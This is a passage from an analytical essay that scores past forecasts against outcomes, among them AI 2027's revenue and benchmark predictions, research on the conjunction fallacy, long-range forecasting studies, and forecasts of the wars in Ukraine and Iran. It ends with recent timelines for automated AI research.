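| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 88% by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 74.5% in mid-2025, 80.9% at year's end |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion for the leading company | $16 billion for three companies together (AI Digest) | About $20 billion for OpenAI, $30.4 billion for all three |
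| Annualised revenue, 2026 | $38 billion for the leading company in September | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together in December (superforecasters) | About $65 billion for Anthropic in September, $100 billion for both in July |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 120 hours | 3 hours (most forecasters, according to Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April; about 27 hours in September, by one estimate |

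*AI 2027* was less accurate than the survey on SWE-bench. Its forecast was 10.5 points too high, compared with seven for the survey, even though it was published months later and looked only three months ahead.

The scenario did much better than the survey on revenue in 2025. Its authors expected more revenue from one company than the survey's median participant expected from three. They had seen a few more months of growth and didn't depend on the survey's outdated starting figure, so at least part of their advantage was better information. But even their figure for September 2026 was about 40% too low. Anthropic's revenue that month was already above the $55 billion they had expected the leading company to reach in December.

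Whether *AI 2027* or the other forecasters came closer on time horizons depends on which estimate of the year-end horizon is right. If the horizon reaches about 53 hours in December, as a four-month doubling time would imply, *AI 2027* will have been 2.3 times too high and the other forecasters 18 times too low. But in October Todd still thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track. At six hours, *AI 2027* would be 20 times too high and the others two times too low. The horizon is uncertain partly because METR had too few long tasks to measure such horizons well, as Cotra had warned in January.

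Both groups overestimated public concern. The survey's median forecast was about three times too high, and the poll *AI 2027* used showed no change.

### The story or the expectations?

These comparisons suggest that the scenario did well mostly because its authors expected faster progress. Aschenbrenner also expected fast progress, but he wrote an argument with graphs instead of a story, and he was about as accurate on revenue as the scenario was overall. The AI Digest's participants gave plain numbers and did well on benchmarks. The groups that missed by years, such as the researchers asked about mathematics, had expected slow progress.

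Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts are the best evidence, because they worked on the same scenario but disagreed about dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028. That implies a pace of about 77% of the scenario's, which is within the measured range of 70 to 90%, so his forecast fits the pace up to August 2026 better than the scenario does. Lifland's median was 2031. If that means the middle of the year, 75 months after publication, his implied pace was 30/75, or 40%, which so far looks too slow.

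The story came closer to the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic than its authors' later forecasting model did. This is only one case, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for it. A proper test would have the same people write a scenario and answer a survey on the same day, addressing the same questions in both.

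## Does more detail make a scenario more or less accurate?

Every detail an author adds makes the whole scenario less likely to come true, but it doesn't necessarily lower the share of claims that come true. Critics of detailed scenarios are usually thinking of the whole story and defenders of the individual claims, so both can be right about the same text.

The critics rely on the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which means that two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Suppose a scenario makes 20 claims and each is 90% likely if the earlier ones come true. The chance that all 20 come true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But if a failed claim does not make the later ones any less likely, a scorer should expect 18 of the 20 (90%) to be true, and the chance of two errors or fewer is about 68%.

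Far fewer claims come true on average if each depends on the one before it, because one false claim then makes every later claim false. The expected number of true claims is 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰, or about 8 out of 20, although the chance that all 20 are true is still 12%. Real scenarios fall between these extremes. In *EPIC 2014*, the claim that the New York Times would sue Googlezon could come true only if Googlezon existed. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that useful AI assistants would come from training on games, but they arrived on time without it.

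The essay *Burdensome Details* makes the critics' case by asking a futurist who has described an arms race how he knows that the other country will be China. An author should name China if he can answer that question, and otherwise write "another country", which is more likely to be true but tells the reader less.

### How detail misleads readers

Added detail can mislead readers because they often raise their estimate of a scenario's probability when they should lower it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the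 two powers would suspend relations.

The forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. They gave the more detailed event more than three times the probability, although it could not be more likely than the suspension alone. Neither the invasion nor the suspension happened. The forecasters made the same mistake about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, estimating 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

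Students did no better. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates about events in 1983, again showing each version to different people. The students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

One objection is that the longer versions gave forecasters information. Those who had not thought of a Soviet invasion of Poland learned of a way relations could break down, and might sensibly have raised their estimates. If so, the first group's 0.14% was too low because its members had not imagined such a possibility. The Poland question cannot rule this out because nobody saw both versions. But *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group cannot have taken its question to mean a suspension without an invasion, since it never read about an invasion.

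Tversky and Kahneman answered the objection better in another experiment, in which they told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that he had suffered a heart attack, or that he had suffered a heart attack and was over 55. The students could compare the two statements directly, yet 58% wrongly chose the longer one. When the age described a second, unrelated man instead, 29% of a new group made the error. Much of the mistake therefore seems to come from the link between age and heart attacks. Scenario writers supply such links all the time, because they want each event to lead to the next.

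A story can also distort probabilities by leaving out the many ways a plan could fail. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of succeeding, the plan fails 88% of the time. But an author who tells the story step by step will find success more likely than failure at every step. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge how likely it is.

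Imagining several scenarios can lead people to give them probabilities that are too high in total. Tetlock tested this for his book *Expert Political Judgment* by having political experts imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its disintegration, and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Scaling that total back to 100% would reduce a scenario's probability from 30% to about 19%.

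The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen. Accuracy fell most among the specialists Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. In this case, the hedgehogs correctly dismissed the stranger possibilities. A reader of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings could repeat the foxes' mistake by judging each to be 15% likely. Those estimates add up to 150%, when the ten endings and all other possible futures should together total 100%.

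### Studies of forecasting methods

These experiments concern what people believe. Testing whether detailed forecasts come true less often requires checking a large number of them, and the consultancy now called BryceTech has done the most extensive work of this kind. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only method and lead time affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and forecasts with short lead times were more accurate than those with long ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

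A larger study in 2012 drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). It too found that forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, then checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. If someone predicted in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000, any year from 1997 to 2003 was good enough. These were the results for methods with more than ten forecasts:

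| Method | Forecasts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The low success rate for scenarios is partly due to a single book, *Facing the Future*, published by the OECD in 1979, which supplied 76 of the 133 scenario forecasts. Only 19 of those 76 came true. Of the other 57, 21 came true, or 37%, about the same rate as for models. Subject matter also contributes, because scenarios produced more than half of the forecasts about the economy, and only 18% of all economic forecasts succeeded. The figure for expert opinion is even less reliable, because nearly all of those forecasts came from one 1964 report.

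Lead time made no clear difference to accuracy in this study. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. This is consistent with the results of Fye and colleagues, whose sample also included shorter forecasts. The rule for success also allowed larger errors on more distant forecasts, with a margin of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one.

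In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study, was not convinced by the random guesses the researchers had compared the forecasts with. He also warned that without a randomised trial it is hard to tell what made some forecasts more accurate than others. Forecasters use numerical trends where good data exist, and those subjects may simply be easier to predict, so restating a war scenario as a numerical trend would not necessarily make it more accurate.

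Both studies measured how much interpretation the forecasts needed, which is closely related to detail, but neither measured detail directly. Mullins found that NASA's *Outlook for Space* had a success rate of 68%, even though 79% of its forecasts needed moderate interpretation. The 1964 report had a success rate of only 16%, although a quarter of its forecasts needed no interpretation. Fye and colleagues likewise found that government documents needed more interpretation than others but had similar success rates. These results give no sign that precise wording made forecasts more or less accurate. However, a researcher who has to interpret a vague forecast may do so generously, which would hide some of its errors.

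### Numbers, dates, mechanisms and incidental details

In the scenarios scored so far, some kinds of detail have been more accurate than others. An author can add a number, a date, a mechanism (how one event causes another) or an incidental detail, which could change without affecting the rest of the story.

| Kind of detail | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Number | *AI 2027*: the leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 (it was about $20 billion) | Kokotajlo in 2021: training a giant model takes a tenth of the computation by 2025 (efficiency improved far more) |
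| Date | Kokotajlo in 2021: AI assistants do serious work in 2026 | All eleven wars |
| Mechanism | Kokotajlo in 2021: models write notes to themselves and build on them | Kokotajlo in 2021: agents come from training on games |
| Incidental detail | Kokotajlo in 2021: Kamala Harris runs for president in 2024 | Kokotajlo in 2021: she wins |

Numerical predictions tended to be accurate when the author extended a correctly measured trend over a short period. The $18 billion figure, for example, extended recent revenue growth. The failed estimate of computation also extended a trend, but Kokotajlo's source had estimated that trend badly.

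Adding a date to a claim cannot make it more likely to be true. Dates were inaccurate in the war scenarios and more accurate in the technology forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, so shifting every date a few years in the same direction would not have helped.

Scenarios that got the outcome right often got the cause wrong. The Soviet Union broke up, as predicted, but without losing a war to NATO, and Kurzweil's remote classrooms arrived because of a pandemic. An outcome can usually come about in several ways, so an author who names one has to get both the outcome and its cause right. A scenario's explanations therefore deserve more scepticism than the outcomes it predicts.

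There is no sign that scenarios with more incidental detail are more accurate. Nobody has scored these details separately, but most of those in earlier sections were wrong, such as Microsoft buying Friendster and Mormons building their own internet. Such details usually have many alternatives and little evidence behind them, though one that comes true can look uncanny.

### The monkeypox exercise

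In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference for 19 senior leaders and experts. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes the scenario. On 15 May 2022, terrorists release monkeypox in the fictional country of Brinia. They got the virus from a poorly supervised laboratory, where someone had engineered it to resist existing vaccines. Three weeks later Brinia has 1,421 cases and four deaths. By 1 December 2023 the disease has infected 3.2 billion people and killed 271 million.

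A real outbreak of monkeypox, now called mpox, began spreading through Europe and North America in May 2022. People shared the report on social media, and NTI added a note to its web page acknowledging that the fictional start date "roughly coincides" with the real one. Almost everything else differed from the scenario. The virus was natural, and existing vaccines worked against it. By the end of 2023 it had caused about 93,000 confirmed cases and fewer than 200 deaths, less than a millionth of the scenario's death toll.

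Scoring the exercise as a forecast, which it was not, shows how much one lucky detail can raise a scenario's mean score. Suppose a scorer marks four claims: that an outbreak begins in May 2022, that terrorists cause it with an engineered virus, that existing vaccines fail, and that 271 million people die. The first claim gets 2 for correctness and 5 for difficulty, because no trend pointed to that month, and multiplying these gives 10 points. The other three claims were badly wrong and get 0. The mean is 2.5, the same as Arb's result for Asimov.

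To judge how much evidence the match provides, one has to ask how much more likely it would be if the designers had real foresight than if they had none. The following figures are invented:

| Result | Chance with foresight | Chance without | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disease and month | 50% | 1% | Foresight, by 50 to 1 |
| Wrong cause | 10% | 50% | No foresight, by 5 to 1 |
| Death toll a million times too high | 1% | 20% | No foresight, by 20 to 1 |

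If the three results are independent, their combined likelihood ratio for foresight is 50 / (5 × 20), or 0.5, which is two to one against it. Someone who looked only at the date would be very confident of the opposite.

The 1% chance of a match also applies to only one exercise. The 2021 exercise was the third in an annual series, and an article published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center mentions exercises over four years. Other organisations run similar ones. If 50 exercises each had a 1% chance of matching a real outbreak, the chance of at least one match would be about 39%, and people would share the one that matched. The designers also didn't pick the disease at random. They had consulted experts, and travellers had already carried monkeypox to Britain, Israel and Singapore in the years before.

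### What detail is good for

Detail is valuable even when it is wrong, because it lets people see the error. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can show that this was wrong, because nobody knows how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. He contrasts it with a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

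That forecast was wrong, since the concentration in 2000 was about 370 parts per million. But it had risen by 43 parts per million from about 327 in 1972, and the forecasters had expected a rise of 53, so it moved at about 0.8 times the predicted pace. *AI 2027* could be scored for pace in the same way only because it gave numbers with dates.

Explaining the mechanism behind a prediction helps for a similar reason. Because Kokotajlo explained that games would lead to agents, he could later see which step had failed. If he had predicted only that agents would arrive in 2026, he would have marked the prediction correct and learned nothing from it. People rarely learn much from incidental details, so an author who wants to be accurate can leave most of them out.

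In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to use detailed scenarios without having to believe any of them in full. Planners first write several different futures. For each one, they write a set of near-term forecast questions whose answers would show whether that future was becoming more likely. Forecasters give each question a probability, and the planners can score these forecasts once the answers are known.

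The choice of questions matters a great deal. Suppose planners give a 5% chance to a scenario in which a country invades a neighbouring island within two years. They might ask whether its government will requisition civilian ferries by June. If they think this is 80% likely should an invasion be coming and 10% likely otherwise, a yes raises the probability of the invasion to:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

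A no lowers the probability of an invasion to about 1%. They could also ask whether the country's leaders will make threatening speeches. If such speeches are 95% likely before an invasion and 90% likely otherwise, a yes raises the probability only from 5% to 5.3%. A scenario full of events like these speeches could look accurate for years without giving anyone a reason to expect the war.

A cluster needs several questions because any one of them can mislead. For example, a government might requisition ferries for an exercise rather than a war. But planners cannot multiply the effects of related questions as if they were independent, because the same exercise might also explain why the government called up reservists.

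The method still depends on somebody's estimates, such as the 80% and the 10% in this example. People who have spent weeks writing the invasion story may overestimate how strongly the ferries point to an invasion, because that explanation is vivid in their minds. Forecasters who have not read the story would be a safer choice to estimate how often governments requisition ferries for other reasons. Someone should also check that the probabilities of all the scenarios, including "none of these", add up to 100%.

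## Were errors about what actors could do, or about what they chose to do?

Forecasters made both kinds of error. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials correctly expected the invasion but thought Kyiv could fall within days. A group of Ukrainian analysts correctly judged that the Russian army was too small to hold the city, and concluded that Russia probably would not attack. In AI scenarios, most claims that failed outright were about the choices of companies, states or the public, but this finding comes from very few texts.

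None of the eleven war scenarios scored earlier came true on its date, so their expectations about the fighting could not be tested. Expectations about the fighting in Ukraine and Iran can be checked against what happened.

### Ukraine, February 2022

By late January 2022 Russia had gathered a large force around Ukraine, and governments disagreed about what it was for. According to Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence*, the White House thought an invasion was likely, and Britain seemed fairly sure that Vladimir Putin was not bluffing. France and Germany seemed to think he was bluffing, and Kyiv played down the threat.

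General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, told members of Congress on 2 and 3 February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours if Russia invaded. He estimated that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers would die, according to Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. Intelligence reports predicted that the city would fall within a week or two at most, according to The Intercept (2022), and the CIA was already planning how to support Ukrainian insurgents after a Russian victory. American officials named 16 February as a possible date for the invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February and never took Kyiv.

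The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, misjudged what Putin would choose to do. In December 2021 it forecast that he was "very unlikely" to invade unoccupied Ukraine that winter (*Forecast Series*, 2022). Kagan, Clark and colleagues (2022) repeated the forecast on 27 January in *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine*. They reasoned that Putin wanted both to control Ukraine and to divide NATO. Conquering the country would unite NATO against him, whereas air strikes and an open move into the occupied part of the Donbas would leave its members arguing about how to respond. They were right that an invasion would unite NATO, but Putin invaded anyway.

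The Ukrainian analysts worked at the Center for Defense Strategies in Kyiv. On 12 February, Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and colleagues (2022), in *Can Ukraine really be invaded?*, counted about 147,000 Russian troops near the border and judged this too few to capture all or most of the country. They expected an advance on Kyiv to be slow, get stuck in mud and suffer "huge losses", and they doubted that Russia could control a city of more than three million people, many of them ready to resist. They wrote that these factors made an attack on Kyiv unlikely. On 19 February they still considered a full-scale occupation unlikely, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv defense experts* (2022). In the last week before the war, Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, also told parliament that the probability of an invasion was low, as Ukrinform's *Reznikov* (2022) reports.

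*Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a later survey of expert forecasts, found that most experts had thought a full invasion of Ukraine improbable, largely because it would do Russia so much harm. They were right about the harm, but they did not think Ukraine was likely to stop an advance on Kyiv outright.

Arb's correctness marks can be given separately for intent (would Russia invade?) and capability (how would the invasion go?):

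| Forecaster | Would Russia invade? | How would it go? | Intent | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American officials | Yes, perhaps on 16 February | Kyiv could fall within days | 2 | 0 |
| Institute for the Study of War | Not that winter | Costly, but Russia could take Kyiv and other major cities | 0 | 1 |
| Center for Defense Strategies | Unlikely | Too few troops and huge losses | 0 | 2 |
| Most experts in the survey | Unlikely | Very costly, but Ukraine probably could not stop the advance on Kyiv | 0 | 1 |

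Nobody in the table was right about both what Russia's army could do and whether Putin would invade. This may not be a coincidence, because a forecaster's view of the army affects how sensible an invasion seems. Someone who thinks Kyiv will fall in three days can easily imagine Putin ordering the attack, while someone who sees that the attack will fail has a good reason to expect him not to order it.

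Putin too overestimated his army, so forecasting his decision to invade required knowing his mistakes as well as his interests. *Utility-based predictions* says most experts underestimated both the Russian leadership's growing willingness to take risks since the mid-2000s and its overconfidence about success, which arose partly because officials told their superiors what they wanted to hear. There was little evidence of either before the invasion.

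American officials had evidence of Russia's military preparations. Western agencies had reportedly intercepted Russian plans to invade Ukraine by early February. The Institute for the Study of War knew of these reports in December but discounted them, writing that Putin "is rarely so obvious". In this case, evidence of those preparations was a better guide than an argument about Putin's interests.

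Reasoning about interests could also lead to the right answer. Rob Lee, a former US Marine officer, argued in January that a ground invasion was likely because Moscow saw Ukraine as permanently hostile and growing stronger, so a war would do Russia less harm now than later. Eugene Chausovsky of the Newlines Institute also weighed Russia's potential gains and losses, but he gave more weight to the losses from invading and concluded that Russia was too risk-averse to do it. Lee did not foresee the scale of the war, though. He thought the most likely operation would stay mostly east of the Dnieper river and might end with a planned withdrawal after a week or two.

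Studies of Russia's past behaviour led to different forecasts about whether it would invade Ukraine. The RAND Corporation had studied 25 Russian interventions since 1991, and Russia Matters thought RAND's findings made an invasion more likely than not. Simon Saradzhyan of Russia Matters had studied seven of Putin's decisions on whether to intervene. He concluded in November 2021 that Putin still had other options and so would not invade yet.

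### Why did so many people overrate the Russian army?

Cohen and O'Brien (2024) argue in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that leading experts were wrong and far too certain. They blame a small community of specialists who had similar training, cited one another and knew much more about Russia than about Ukraine.

The historian Hew Strachan gives several examples of how analysts misjudged the military balance in a foreword to a study, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprinted. Analysts compared Russia's 900,000 active troops with Ukraine's 209,000, but Russia had only about 175,000 on the border, for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. British officers who had trained Ukrainian soldiers sent home reports on their work, but officials filed these under defence cooperation and did not pass them to the senior people assessing the military balance.

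Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, defends the specialists. She writes that the expectation of a quick Russian victory was "far from a consensus view", and that some specialists had warned for years against exaggerating Russia's strength. In her account, politicians and commentators created that exaggerated image after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. She also thinks better analysis can improve estimates only to a limited extent, because morale and leadership are hard to measure and the same army can succeed in one war and fail in another.

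Cohen and O'Brien answer that anyone who believed war was so unpredictable should have sounded less certain. This is a strong reply to the experts who did sound certain, but it doesn't show how many did. The experts in the survey did not expect Ukraine to stop the advance on Kyiv, which supports Cohen and O'Brien, but many of them expected a long and costly conflict, which supports Renz.

Cohen and O'Brien also list excuses that forecasters made afterwards. One was that they had almost been right. Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport outside Kyiv on the first day, and if they had held it, a Russian column might have raced into the capital and brought down the government. Cohen and O'Brien doubt that the column would have fared well in a hostile city full of armed civilians. Another excuse was that Putin and his security service had spoiled a competent army's plan. Cohen and O'Brien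 reply that Putin was not responsible for the poor logistics or for the tactics that exposed armoured columns to ambush.

A simpler defense of Milley is that he reportedly said Kyiv "could" fall within 72 hours, which is nearly impossible to disprove if taken literally. The table gives him a 0 on the assumption that he meant this was likely, which is apparently how his listeners understood him. A stricter scorer would leave the claim unscored, as Luu would have done with predictions that something "may well" happen.

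The line between capability and intent is also less clear than the table suggests. Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, later admitted that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight. Soldiers and civilians choose whether to resist, although analysts usually count their will to fight as part of a country's strength. Analysts therefore misjudged what Russia could do partly because they misjudged what Ukrainians would choose to do.

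### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March, and three months later ordinary commercial traffic was still below a tenth of its earlier level, according to CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* (2026).

Weinberger and Schweizer's book from 1996 has a dated war with Iran, but it is very different from the real one. A more useful comparison is an old belief described by Childress (2026), in *The Strait Iran Cannot Let Go Of*. For decades, he writes, the conventional wisdom was that Iran could close the strait at will, and that this threat made an attack on Iran unthinkable. The marks are in brackets:

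| Question | Weinberger and Schweizer, for 1999 | Conventional wisdom | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the war? | Iran (0) | Nobody, because the threat deters an attack (0) | The United States and Israel |
| What does Iran do? | Tries to seize the Gulf's oil and strikes Italy with a nuclear weapon (0) | Closes the strait if attacked (2) | It closed the strait after four days |
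| How well does it work? | Untested, because it is a different war | It severely disrupts the world's oil supply (2) | Tanker traffic fell by more than 90% within days |

The conventional wisdom that Childress calls correct was right only about what Iran could do. Anyone who relied on it in January 2026 would have predicted that nobody would attack. It is also weaker evidence than the Ukrainian forecasts, because it had no date or single author and Childress summarised it after the event.

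A claim that Iran could keep the strait closed would have scored 2 in June but only 1 in August. About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait before the war. In August, *The Iran war could last 'deep into 2027'* (Ma, 2026) reported several estimates of how much was getting out. The data company Vortexa put the average over the previous month at 6 to 7 million barrels a day, about a third of the old level. The American energy secretary gave a weekly average of 8 million, and other American officials said about 10 million. American bombing had damaged Iran's radar, so tankers could slip out at night with their transponders switched off.

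The closure also hurt Iran. Childress reports that after the United States blockaded Iranian ports in April, Iran's oil exports fell from about 1.85 million barrels a day to 567,000. In his view, the conventional wisdom had not distinguished between closing the strait and holding it.

As in Ukraine, a question about military capability turned out to depend on people's choices. American warships had intercepted nearly every Iranian missile, drone and boat that attacked them, yet most merchant ships stayed away from Hormuz, because insurers and shipowners decide whether a voyage is worth the risk. A writer in the CIMSEC series noted that this had already happened in the Red Sea. Warships there had stopped most attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement from January 2024, but container traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about 75% and did not recover. A forecaster who knew this could have expected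 similar trouble at Hormuz without special knowledge of Iran.

In both wars, people who expected peace because an attack would do the attacker too much harm were right about much of that harm, but the attack happened anyway. These two cases don't show that the prospect of harm fails to deter governments, because the sample contains only wars that happened, so every forecast of peace in it had to be wrong. The forecast of peace was right in all eleven earlier scenarios.

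### Sorting the AI claims

The scoring tables for Kokotajlo's essay (2025 and 2026 only), *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* contain 29 marked claims between them. They can be sorted into four types:

- **Measured trend:** a quantity keeps growing as it has before, such as Nvidia's revenue.
- **Technical mechanism:** developers build AI in a certain way, or it becomes able to do something, such as hacking.
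- **Physical construction:** factories, chips or data centres are ready by a certain time.
- **Choice:** companies, states or the public behave in a certain way. This includes claims about who is ahead of whom, since these depend on what rivals spend, publish and copy.

| Type | Claims | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Share right | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 1.60 |
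| Technical mechanism | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 45% | 1.36 |
| Physical construction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Choice | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 33% | 0.83 |
| All | 29 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 45% | 1.21 |

The difference is clearest among the claims that failed outright. Six of the seven were about choices, including the predictions that the internet would split into ideological territories, that China would merge its AI projects and that open models would fall further behind. The seventh was a technical claim that training on games would produce agents.

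If the seven failures had fallen on the 29 claims at random, the chance of six or more being among the 12 choices would be only about 1%. But much of this result depends on a few debatable classifications. The claims that an AI would write most of a popular LessWrong post and that AI companions would play video games with their users count as choices here, but a scorer could reasonably call both technical, since they also depend on what AI can do. The share right would then be 40% for choices and 38% for technical claims, and the 1% chance would rise to about 16%.

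The comparison also confounds the type of claim with how far ahead it was made. Seven of the 12 claims about choices come from Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, whose predictions were for four or five years ahead. In *AI 2027*, claims about choices were no less likely to be fully right than technical claims. Two of the four claims about choices were fully right and two were wrong, while two of the six technical claims were fully right and the other four were partly right.

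The difference may come partly from the marking scale. Technology often arrives late or in a slightly different form, which earns a partial mark, but a government predicted to merge its country's AI projects either does so or doesn't.

There are too few scored claims about construction to give a percentage, and the other evidence is mixed. Computing power mostly kept pace with the forecast in *AI 2027*, but chip factories came later than Kokotajlo predicted, and the largest training clusters were smaller than Aschenbrenner's trend implied.

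Spicer's review of the essay's claims for 2022 to 2024 suggests the same pattern as the table. His impression was that specific technical claims did better than claims about broader effects on society, but he formed it by skimming his results and didn't sort the claims by type or publish a percentage for each.

### Cases that do not fit

The State of AI Report's record is the best evidence that choices are not always hard to predict. Its predictions were least accurate on geopolitics and investment and most accurate on companies' products and behaviour. They looked only a year ahead, and companies had often already shown what they were planning. Forecasting a product launch may be more like forecasting an invasion from intercepted plans than like guessing what a government will want in five years.

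States' choices were not always unpredictable either. Kokotajlo foresaw American export controls on chips, which even came early on one reading of his essay.

Revenue also complicates the pattern, because it depends on millions of people and businesses choosing to pay for AI, yet the AI Digest's participants and *AI 2027* both underestimated it. So did Cotra, although she had overestimated nearly every benchmark. Kokotajlo was right that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots, but his figure was too low. Forecasters therefore did not always expect society to react more strongly to AI than it did, although Kokotajlo seems to have made that error about propaganda.

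Some of the largest errors were also in forecasts of what AI could do, and many of these forecasts were too slow. Kokotajlo's date for Diplomacy was more than two years too late, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 were apparently decades too late about the Millennium Prize Problems. The 29 claims contain few errors this large because their authors already expected fast progress. If the researchers' forecasts were sorted in the same way, technical claims might look like the weakest type.

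### Errors with a common source

Several of the AI scenarios' wrong predictions about actors' choices came from the same kind of reasoning as the forecasts that Russia would not invade. The forecaster judged what would serve an actor's interests and assumed the actor would agree. Kokotajlo reasoned this way about online moderation, which seemed to serve technology companies' politics, and about chatbots' feelings, where he gave market forces too much weight.

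These errors are not independent, because the 29 claims come from only three texts. Kokotajlo wrote one and co-wrote another, and Aschenbrenner shared Kokotajlo's expectation of fast progress. A single wrong assumption about how companies respond to incentives could have made several claims wrong. The 1% figure therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is, even if no claim is reclassified.

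The scorer also assigned the types after the outcomes were known, with Spicer's impression already in mind. Someone who knows that AI companions did not become popular may be inclined to classify them as a matter of consumer choice. A fairer test would have two people sort the claims independently before anyone knows the results. Most of the claims that *AI 2027* makes about 2027 can still be sorted this way.

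## What does the record imply for AI scenarios whose dates are still ahead?

The early successes of *AI 2027* are weak evidence for its later chapters. Its authors now rely more on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up, and their newest forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### The forecast for 2027

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

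A company has a SAR when it would rather do its research with AI and no people than with the world's best researchers and no AI. TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at almost all mental tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. An AI could be a SAR without being TED-AI, for example if it designed excellent experiments but was a poor trial lawyer.

The authors used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

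| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The methods give similar dates, but they rely heavily on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date is the least reliable. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave this acceleration less than a 4% chance. Something in the model was therefore probably wrong, and the few runs that happened to match the acceleration may be a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

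### Dates that moved later and then earlier

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later until January 2026, but the authors' dates have moved earlier since then. The table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder, which exists once a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
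| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The change in April came partly from new evidence, since new models had continued the fast trend on METR's tests, and partly from a change of judgement. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

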